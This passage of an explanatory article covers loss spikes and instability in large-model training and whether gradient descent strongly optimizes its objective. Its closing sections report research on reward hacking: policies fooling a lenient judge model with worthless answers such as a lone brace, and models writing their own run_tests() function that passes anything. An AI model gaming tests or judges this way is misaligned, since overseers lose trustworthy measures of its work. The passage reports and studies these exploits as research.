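| 375B, second phase | 71 | 38 | 11 | 62% |

The largest model was the least stable for the length of its run, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 7B model was far less stable than the 32B. The timing of the spikes probably depends on the learning rate. K2-V2 and the 0.9B model, whose learning rates decreased gradually, had most of their spikes early, whereas the other runs stayed at their peak learning rate and had spikes throughout. The K2 Team offers this explanation as a hypothesis. It is consistent with the 375B model's next stage of training, which mostly used lower learning rates and had only 12 episodes in 57,000 steps, most of them barely above the detection limit.

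Most spikes were short, and half of those in the first phase of the 375B run lasted four steps or fewer. One of the worst began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers restarted from step 82,001, and the second attempt passed the same point without a spike.

Gradient size gave almost no warning of loss spikes. In both phases of the 375B run, an unusually large gradient was associated with a coming spike only in the last ten steps before it, and those steps may already have been part of the spike. The two-weight example behaves similarly, since its gradient grows together with the error.

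### Bad batches or vulnerable weights

Skipping batches after a spike makes sense if particular examples cause it. The PaLM team tested whether they do by starting from a different checkpoint and training on the batches around a spike. No spike appeared, so the batches caused the original spike, if at all, only in combination with a particular state of the weights.

The *K2-Horizon* runs also suggest that bad batches alone aren't enough to cause spikes. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches at every step, but had 509 and 105 spike episodes. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, as well as their peak learning rate, but had 226 and 33. If bad batches were enough, the counts within each pair should be closer. These aren't controlled comparisons, though, because the models' architectures differ and the detector measures each run against its own noise.

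A longer episode in the 375B run shows how much the choice of restart checkpoint can matter. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 nats, above the 12.4 nats from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. After restarts from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 had another spike within a few steps of it. A restart from step 196,000 passed that point without a spike. If the replay used the same batches in the same order, the extra steps must have changed the weights or optimizer averages enough that those batches no longer caused a spike.

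Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested the role of data more directly by training small models at high learning rates. When they ignored the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss, the visible spikes disappeared, but the model learned less well. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Individual examples can therefore set off a spike in a model already close to instability, but removing them doesn't make the model stable.

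### Adam's memory of past gradients

One proposed source of instability is a delay in Adam. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If the gradients for a weight have been tiny for a long time, the second average is tiny too. When the gradients suddenly grow, that average takes time to catch up, so Adam divides by a number that is too small.

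The severity of this problem depends on how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes. For example, a weight's gradient might jump from almost nothing to a large constant value while the average of the gradient keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step. If the average of squared gradients keeps 99.9 per cent, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate before returning to the learning rate itself. If it keeps 95 per cent, they peak at only 1.1 times the learning rate.

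In 2023, Wortsman and co-authors found evidence for this delay in models trained on images and text. Loss spikes came one to eight steps after the average fell behind the squared gradients, and limiting the resulting updates made training more stable.

*K2-V2* and *K2-Horizon* both mention this delay as a likely contributor to spikes. But the K2-Horizon runs used the 95 per cent setting, which limits each weight's step to about 1.2 times the learning rate once training is under way, whatever the sequence of gradients. A long memory therefore can't be the main cause of their spikes. The network could still move further than usual if many weights' gradients suddenly agreed, because most gradients are noisy and their averages partly cancel.

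### Attention scores and noisy data

In a transformer, attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. It computes a score for each pair, the inner product of two vectors divided by the square root of their dimension, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores grow very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token, and a small percentage change in a score can shift the weights sharply. Raising a score of 1,800 by 1 per cent adds 18 to it and multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 66 million.

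High learning rates are one cause of this growth. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether noisy text is another. They inserted random tokens into clean text, trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 steps, so brief spikes didn't count. None of the models diverged on clean text.

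Many runs diverged when the training data contained noise. In a model with 540 million weights, no run diverged when 30 per cent of the tokens were noise, and all 20 did at 70 per cent. Random tokens from a small set were more harmful than random tokens from the whole vocabulary, but whether the tokens in the set were common or rare made little difference. The effect of set size may explain why an earlier study that drew noise from the whole vocabulary found no divergence. Noise in real data often comes from a small set too, such as the digits and letters in a long identification code.

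Deeper models were much more sensitive, while extra width had a limited effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15 per cent of runs with only 5 per cent noise. Chance also played a large part. Four runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model differed only in their seeds, and two of them diverged.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues could distinguish the effects of noisy data from those of a high learning rate by the largest attention score at step 1,000. Settings with a high learning rate began to diverge when this score exceeded about 4,000, while settings with noisy data began to diverge above about 1,800. These thresholds held across the model sizes they examined, but depend on the step at which the score is measured. In these experiments, runs with scores below 1,800 were safe, and a score between the two thresholds suggested that the data was the source of instability.

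An architectural change called QK-layernorm prevented all of these divergences, even at 70 per cent noise. It rescales both vectors to a standard size before computing their inner product. With 128 numbers per vector, the score then can't exceed about 11, apart from any scaling that the network learns. But QK-layernorm doesn't make the noisy data as useful as clean text. Among runs that stayed stable without it, those trained on clean text had the lowest loss on clean tokens.

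### Output scores and rounding errors

A model's last layer gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A steady drift in the average logit often precedes divergence, even though adding the same number to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

The drift comes from Adam. For each prediction, the gradient with respect to the scores is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Both lists add up to 1, so the gradient adds up to zero, and a plain gradient step doesn't move the average of the last layer's weights. Adam rescales the gradients for common and rare tokens differently, so its updates no longer add up to zero. The resulting small shifts can accumulate over a long run.

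Chen and colleagues argue that the drift is harmful because of rounding. Large models are usually trained with BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are less than 0.01 apart, but between 256 and 512 they are 2 apart. In an earlier example, a model had to score token A above token B by 0.85 to give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If both scores are near 300, rounding changes this difference to 0 or 2, and A's probability becomes 0.5 or 0.88.

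To test this, they trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the last layer. Models that stored and computed this layer in BF16 diverged first. Those that stored it in 32 bits but computed in BF16, the usual arrangement, diverged later. Models that used 32 bits throughout the layer remained stable with all five seeds, although their scores also grew. Without the rounding error from BF16, growing scores were therefore not enough to cause divergence within this training time.

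These failures came late in training. Two models with 404 million weights had nearly the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call such failures time bombs. Longer training makes them more likely, which is a concern because developers now train models on far more tokens per weight than they used to.

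The experiments used high learning rates to produce in small models the instability that normally occurs in large ones. The precision test used a peak learning rate of 0.1, more than 100 times the highest rate in the K2-Horizon pretraining runs, and no weight decay, which delays the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully apply to large models at ordinary rates.

Rounding inside attention can also destabilize training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, studied FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly. Biased errors in its gradient calculation accumulated in a few directions of the weight updates. A monitor for this pattern responded before the overall loss got worse, so it may give the early warning that gradient size does not.

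### What the remedies treat

Most remedies act on one of these mechanisms, and several don't remove the original cause.

| Remedy | What it changes | Problem it treats |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, or a gradual increase at the start | Raises the curvature that training can tolerate | Steps too large for the curvature |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks a gradient whose total size exceeds a limit | Single batches with extreme gradients |
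| Shorter memory for squared gradients | Lets Adam's second average catch up sooner | Oversized steps after a sudden change |
| QK-layernorm | Keeps attention vectors at a standard size | Growth of attention scores |
| z-loss | Penalises large output scores | Drift of output scores |
| μ-centering | Subtracts the average output vector after each step | Drift of output scores |
| SGD with momentum on the last layer | Keeps the gradient's zero sum | Drift of output scores |
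| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | Reduces rounding error | The damage done by drift |
| Cleaning the data | Removes random tokens | Divergence caused by noise |
| Rollback, with or without skipping batches | Returns to weights from before the spike | A spike that has already happened |

The PaLM team introduced z-loss, which adds λ(ln Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores and λ is usually 0.0001. If every score rises by 100 from a point where ln Z is zero, the cross-entropy doesn't change, but the penalty rises from 0 to 1 nat, so training now favors small scores.

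Chen and colleagues found that z-loss, μ-centering and SGD with momentum on the last layer each prevented the time bombs in their 28-million-weight models and kept the rounding error small. At the highest learning rate they tried on the larger model, only SGD remained stable. Using 32-bit precision in the last layer also works, but it takes the most computation because this layer contains one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model.

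A remedy that seems to stabilize one model may not stabilize others. The K2 Team introduced a grouped form of normalization, which limits how large any single number in a layer can get, and reports that it made training substantially more stable. The 7B model used it and still had the second most rollbacks per step, after the 375B model, which didn't use it.

### What spikes do to the final loss

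A model can recover from a loss spike without ending up at a higher loss. The two-weight run ended at a lower loss than before its spike, and at a flatter minimum. 154 spike episodes remained in the run that produced the 375B model's final weights. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training then continued as before.

Longer spikes can do lasting damage. The *K2-V2* engineers let short spikes pass but rolled back training after long ones, which they had seen sometimes make the model worse at other tasks. We don't know how much the remaining spikes affected either model's final loss, because measuring this would require a comparison with a run that had no spikes.

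Divergence is easier to judge because it requires no second run for comparison. An earlier checkpoint of the diverged run had a lower loss, so the run did not end at a global minimum, whatever the minimum loss is.

A finished model's smooth loss curve can hide such failures. In the first phase of the 375B run, 69 per cent of the spike episodes happened on branches that the engineers later discarded. The deepest rollback repeated 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

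The optimizer also sometimes needed help to get past loss spikes. After the trouble near step 199,555, new spikes appeared near step 200,520. The monitor restarted training from step 200,500 more than 40 times, but the run got past them only after a rollback to step 200,000. The K2 Team set no limit on restarts so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could then choose an earlier checkpoint.

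## Is training a strong or a weak optimizer of its objective?

A method that finds the best score might do so in a way nobody intended, so it matters how strongly training optimizes its objective. Gradient descent can fit 50,000 random labels, which suggests that it is a strong optimizer, but large runs sometimes need an engineer's help to get past a loss spike, which suggests that it is a weak one. People disagree partly because they use "strong" in different senses.

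### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the concern in *Edge instantiation* (2016), an article on the website Arbital. Even if a scoring function gives a high score to the outcome people want, the highest-scoring solution often lies at an extreme of the possibilities and may not resemble what they had in mind.

The first example in the Arbital article is a proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill all the space it could reach with molecular smiley faces. With a fixed supply of material, making the most faces requires making each one as small as possible. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

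Capping the score doesn't necessarily help. In another example, an agent scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected score will still build copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron if that raises the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

A search that considers only a few options may never find the extreme one. A system meant to produce smiles might do so by making people happy while its options are limited, and behave differently only once it has more. In Arbital's examples, an agent searches over actions, whereas training searches over weights. Training could go wrong by selecting weights at some extreme of the loss, or by producing a network that itself searches for extreme actions. The strength of training directly affects only which weights are selected.

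### Three meanings of strength

Training could count as a strong optimizer because it reaches very low loss, because random weights would almost never do as well, or because it finds rare, isolated solutions. It can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

The improbability is easiest to calculate for random labels. Ten classes and 50,000 images allow 10^50,000 different labellings. Whatever a network with random weights outputs, a random labelling matches it on every image with probability 10^−50,000. Each halving of the probability counts as one bit, so a perfect fit amounts to

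50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits

of selection over guessing. The network of Zhang and colleagues that got 330 of these labels wrong still achieved about 162,000 bits. Trying random weights until one setting fitted every label would take about 10^50,000 attempts. Attri and Guth allowed their networks at most about 46,000 updates.

Gradient descent is therefore far better than random search at this task, but the number of bits doesn't measure how hard the task is. A program that copies the labels into a table achieves the same 166,000 bits in one pass without searching. The total is large because it adds up 50,000 gains of 3.3 bits each, and each gain lowers the loss a little. Finding which subset of 30 input bits determines a parity takes only 30 bits of selection, yet gradient descent fails at it because finding part of the subset hardly changes the loss.

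The calculation doesn't apply to true labels. A network with random weights tends to give similar images similar outputs, and similar images often have the same true label. Random weights therefore probably have a better chance of fitting the true labels, and fitting them takes fewer bits of selection.

### The argument that training is strong

The argument for expecting extreme solutions from training has three premises:

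1. Training reaches a near-minimal loss.
2. Anything that reaches a near-minimal loss is a strong optimizer.
3. Strong optimizers pick extreme solutions.

Some people argue that SGD is in effect a global optimizer. They say that extra weights let a network follow many possible solutions in parallel, and that momentum, dropout and minibatch noise help it get past small barriers. They also argue that a guarantee of reaching the exact minimum has little practical value, and that SGD should be judged by how good a solution it finds for a given amount of computation, a standard by which it beats most alternatives. Finally, they say that SGD with repeated random restarts would eventually find the global minimum, if the best result is kept.

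The point about restarts is true but proves little, because random guessing has the same guarantee given unlimited time. Restarts would help many of the small student networks that failed to match their teachers, but a network that can't learn a parity would most likely fail again each time. The point about computation is better, but it supports a different claim, since SGD can be the best method available for a problem and still stop well above the minimum.

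Whether a method reaches the global minimum also depends on the loss. On a convex loss, going downhill is enough, so reaching the minimum doesn't require a powerful search. The evidence that training reaches a near-minimal loss comes mostly from overparameterized networks trained on a fixed dataset. For language model pretraining, nobody knows the minimum loss.

### Low loss without a powerful search

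Suppose a model outputs w₁ + w₂ and its only training example has the label 1. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss, and gradient descent reaches the line from any starting point if its steps are small enough. It succeeds because there are many solutions and the loss decreases all the way to them. Overparameterized networks have a more complicated loss, but they also have many global minima, so reaching one is weak evidence that training could find a rare solution.

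In *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* (2020), Edouard Harris proposes that gradient descent's true objective is a vanishing gradient, since it stops wherever the gradient is zero. A saddle point, a bad local minimum and a global minimum all meet that objective equally well. On this view, widening a network makes the points where descent stops better match the designer's goal of low loss, but doesn't systematically make gradient descent more capable.

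In a comment under the article, Harris writes that the stated form of this objective is wrong. One problem shows up near the saddle point of the surface x² − y². A run that starts at (0, 0.1) has a gradient of size 0.2, and every step takes it further from the saddle and makes the gradient larger. A method that minimised the gradient would move toward the saddle. Still, Harris's observation about where descent stops doesn't depend on the formula, and it undermines the premise that a low loss requires a strong optimizer, because a change to the network can lower the final loss a great deal while the search stays as local as before.

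### Whether the lowest loss is an extreme

The line w₁ + w₂ = 1 includes extreme solutions, such as (1000, −999). Every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value even though it is unconstrained. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the line. Russell's observation applies to the smiley faces because making each face smaller allows more of them. A bigger difference between the weights wouldn't lower the loss, so gradient descent doesn't push it to an extreme.

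The training loss similarly doesn't determine how a network behaves on inputs outside the training set. Many weight settings share the minimum, and networks that had memorised the same random labels disagreed on new images. Which of these networks training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the path that training takes. Those influences could still favour a harmful network, but a lower training loss would then be a poor measure of the danger, because the danger would come from them.

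A loss on fixed examples also has a lower bound. Squared loss can't fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, no change to the weights can improve it. The score in the cauldron example has a limit too, but that agent is unsure whether it will succeed and can improve its odds by acting on the world. The training loss is a calculation on stored inputs and labels, so once the network reproduces the labels, there is no remaining chance of failure to reduce.

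Cross-entropy is a partial exception because it can keep falling as the weights grow without limit. This pushes the network's confidence to an extreme and can make it overconfident on new inputs. On the training examples, though, the network only becomes extremely confident in the given labels.

An open-ended reward, such as a count of smiles or a game score, has no such limit, because a higher score is always possible. The premise that strong optimizers pick extreme solutions is therefore much more plausible for these rewards than for a loss on fixed examples.

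A bounded loss can also be lowest for the wrong behavior. If the labels record which answers human raters approved of, a network minimizes the loss by predicting their approval, even for answers that fooled them. Better optimization would then reproduce the raters' mistakes more faithfully. Some people worried about AI deception would therefore prefer that training stop at simpler rules rather than find the most accurate model of the raters.

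### The argument that training is weak

The opposite argument is that gradient descent should rarely find the extreme solutions that cause concern, because it takes only local steps and misses solutions that are known to exist, as the experiments with parities, teachers and pruned networks show.

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* records a more sweeping version of this argument. The discussion is about whether training approximates Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable method that predicts by weighing all possible programs. One participant, Kaarel, argues that the wheel is a simple idea that humans can invent by thinking, but that local learning, such as evolution, struggles to find. Kaarel adds that SGD probably couldn't invent most mathematical concepts at any scale that fits in the universe, even though these concepts are useful for prediction.

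The wheel is a good illustration if a partly formed wheel is useless, because then no series of small improvements leads to a complete one. The claim about mathematics is a conjecture. Language models that know a lot of mathematics don't refute it, because they can learn concepts from human writing without inventing them, but they don't support it either.

The argument also depends on harmful solutions being hard to find in the way that parities are. A partly learned parity brings almost no benefit, but a shortcut that works on some examples lowers the loss as soon as the network begins to use it, and lowers it further with greater use. Gradient descent could therefore easily miss every parity and still find every such shortcut.

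Weak training doesn't guarantee a weak agent either. Arbital points out that an agent which settles for any good enough plan can still end up with an extreme one if just one stage of its thinking maximises something. For example, the stage that proposes plans might pick whichever takes up the least disk space. By the same reasoning, training could stop well above its minimum and still produce a network that searches hard when someone uses it.

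### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning matters here because its objective can be open-ended and it has no fixed training set. A model, called the policy in this setting, generates its own answers or actions. A program, a person or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. An answer or action the policy never generates has no effect on training.

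The mathematics is simple for one question with a fixed list of possible answers. Suppose the policy gives each answer a a score θₐ and turns the scores into probabilities π(a) with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If V is the average reward and r(a) the reward for answer a, then

∂V/∂θₐ = π(a) (r(a) − V).

If an excellent answer has a probability of one in a million, its gradient is therefore at most about a millionth of its advantage over the average. In ordinary supervised training, the label identifies the right answer, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that answer's score has size 1 − π(a), which is largest when the answer is improbable.

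A variant called the natural policy gradient rescales the update, which removes the factor π(a). The table shows roughly how many steps each method needs to raise the probability of the better answer to one half when there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. Both methods use exact gradients and a step size of 0.1.

| Method | Starting at 1 per cent | Starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
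| Supervised training on the better answer | 28 | 74 |
| Natural policy gradient | 46 | 138 |
| Plain policy gradient | 540 | 5 million |

In this example, the plain gradient for the better answer is p(1 − p), where p is its probability, and this is also the variance of the reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a more general connection for language models. When a model's answers to a prompt all get nearly the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low. This also holds for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. A run can therefore level off far from the best policy even without a local maximum there.

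### Global convergence without a useful time limit

Policy gradient methods do have a global guarantee under idealised conditions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that plain gradient ascent converges to the best policy, even though the objective isn't concave (the equivalent of convex when maximising). The proof covers an agent that moves between a finite number of states, with a separate adjustable score for every action in every state and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. The gradients must be exact, some training episodes must start in each state, and the step size must be at most (1 − γ)³/8, where γ is below 1 and a reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one.

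The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The best policy always picks the best action, so the scores would have to become infinite to represent it exactly, much like weights under cross-entropy. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because they share weights between states.

Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of states to show why the choice of starting states matters. The agent always starts at one end, the only reward is at the other end, and in each state the policy moves forward with a probability below 1/4, so the agent almost never reaches the reward. With 600 states between the ends, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy is far from optimal. In practice, an agent that estimated this gradient from its own attempts would get an estimate of zero.

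Starting in every state isn't enough to make convergence fast. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state, begin with equal probabilities for every action and give the method exact gradients. With |S| states and step size η, coming within 0.07 of the best average value takes at least

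(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where c₁ and c₂ are constants and γ is above 0.96. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look.

The delay arises because the main states form a chain, and each can be learned only after earlier ones. Each state's learning time is at least about the 1.5th power of the learning time for the state two places before it. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, attributes the slowness to the probability of the best action getting close to zero, as in the two-answer example.

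This limit applies to one algorithm on an artificial worst-case problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states there are. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 200,000 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain the practical success of PPO, which builds on the natural gradient. But the bound again assumes exact gradients, whereas a real run has to sample a rare action before it can learn anything about it.

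### Loopholes that reinforcement learning finds

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated, without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks that require tools and counts how often they exploit such flaws. In its comparison, the rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The survey notes that the comparison covers only one model family under one test protocol. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but doesn't show which exploits it encourages.

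Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that a reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent need not value or seek the reward itself. On this view, one has to predict the result of training from what the policy does during training and which parts of that earn a reward, rather than from which policy would score highest.

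Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a prediction of this kind, although they don't present it as a test of Turner's essay. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For 14 such patterns, they measured how often the model produced the pattern before this training and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers per training step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded uses per step at the start of training.

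On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three 300-step control runs led to no exploitation, even with the most vulnerable judge. The researchers therefore taught the policy to produce the patterns occasionally before reinforcement learning began. Exploitation then rose sharply in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. The first pattern to rise had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

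Training was a weak search for these rare loopholes, at least over 300 steps. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. If the judge accepts a pattern 60 per cent of the time, the pattern would have to appear in about one answer in 80 to reach an exposure of 1.92. In the untaught policy, all 14 patterns together appeared in one answer in 9,200. A longer run might find them. Patterns that took off had first collected at least 234 rewards. At its initial rate, the untaught policy would need about 8,400 steps to collect that many, even if the judge accepted every one, though reinforcement along the way would shorten this.

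Once exploiting a loophole earns rewards regularly, the behavior can spread quickly. In *SimHack*, a Google Research study, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. In one version, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution, but it isn't shown the function. It can write its own run_tests() that passes anything, and the reward system accepts the result. Such hacks can be rare at first and later dominate training.

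The time it took for hacks to make up half of all answers depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, as well as the starting rate of hacking. One policy that hacked more often at the start took longer than another that hacked less. Deng and colleagues found that generating more answers per problem can shorten this time, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. Using a simulation of training, they chose orderings of the same problems that lengthened it by 96.6 per cent on average compared with four standard orderings.

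These hacks were not extreme solutions in Yudkowsky's sense, because a correct program earns the same full reward as a successful hack. A policy that solved every problem honestly would also reach the maximum. Hacking raises the model's reward because the model can't solve many of the problems. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation in any of their 12 runs on easy problems. Their training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. A rewarded answer has a weight of 2.5 in the update if it is the only success among the eight, but 0.35 if it is one of seven.

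Reward hacking can therefore be a sign that training is weak at finding the intended solution. A stronger search might find legitimate solutions to more of the hard problems, which would reduce the advantage of hacks, but it would also sample more loopholes.
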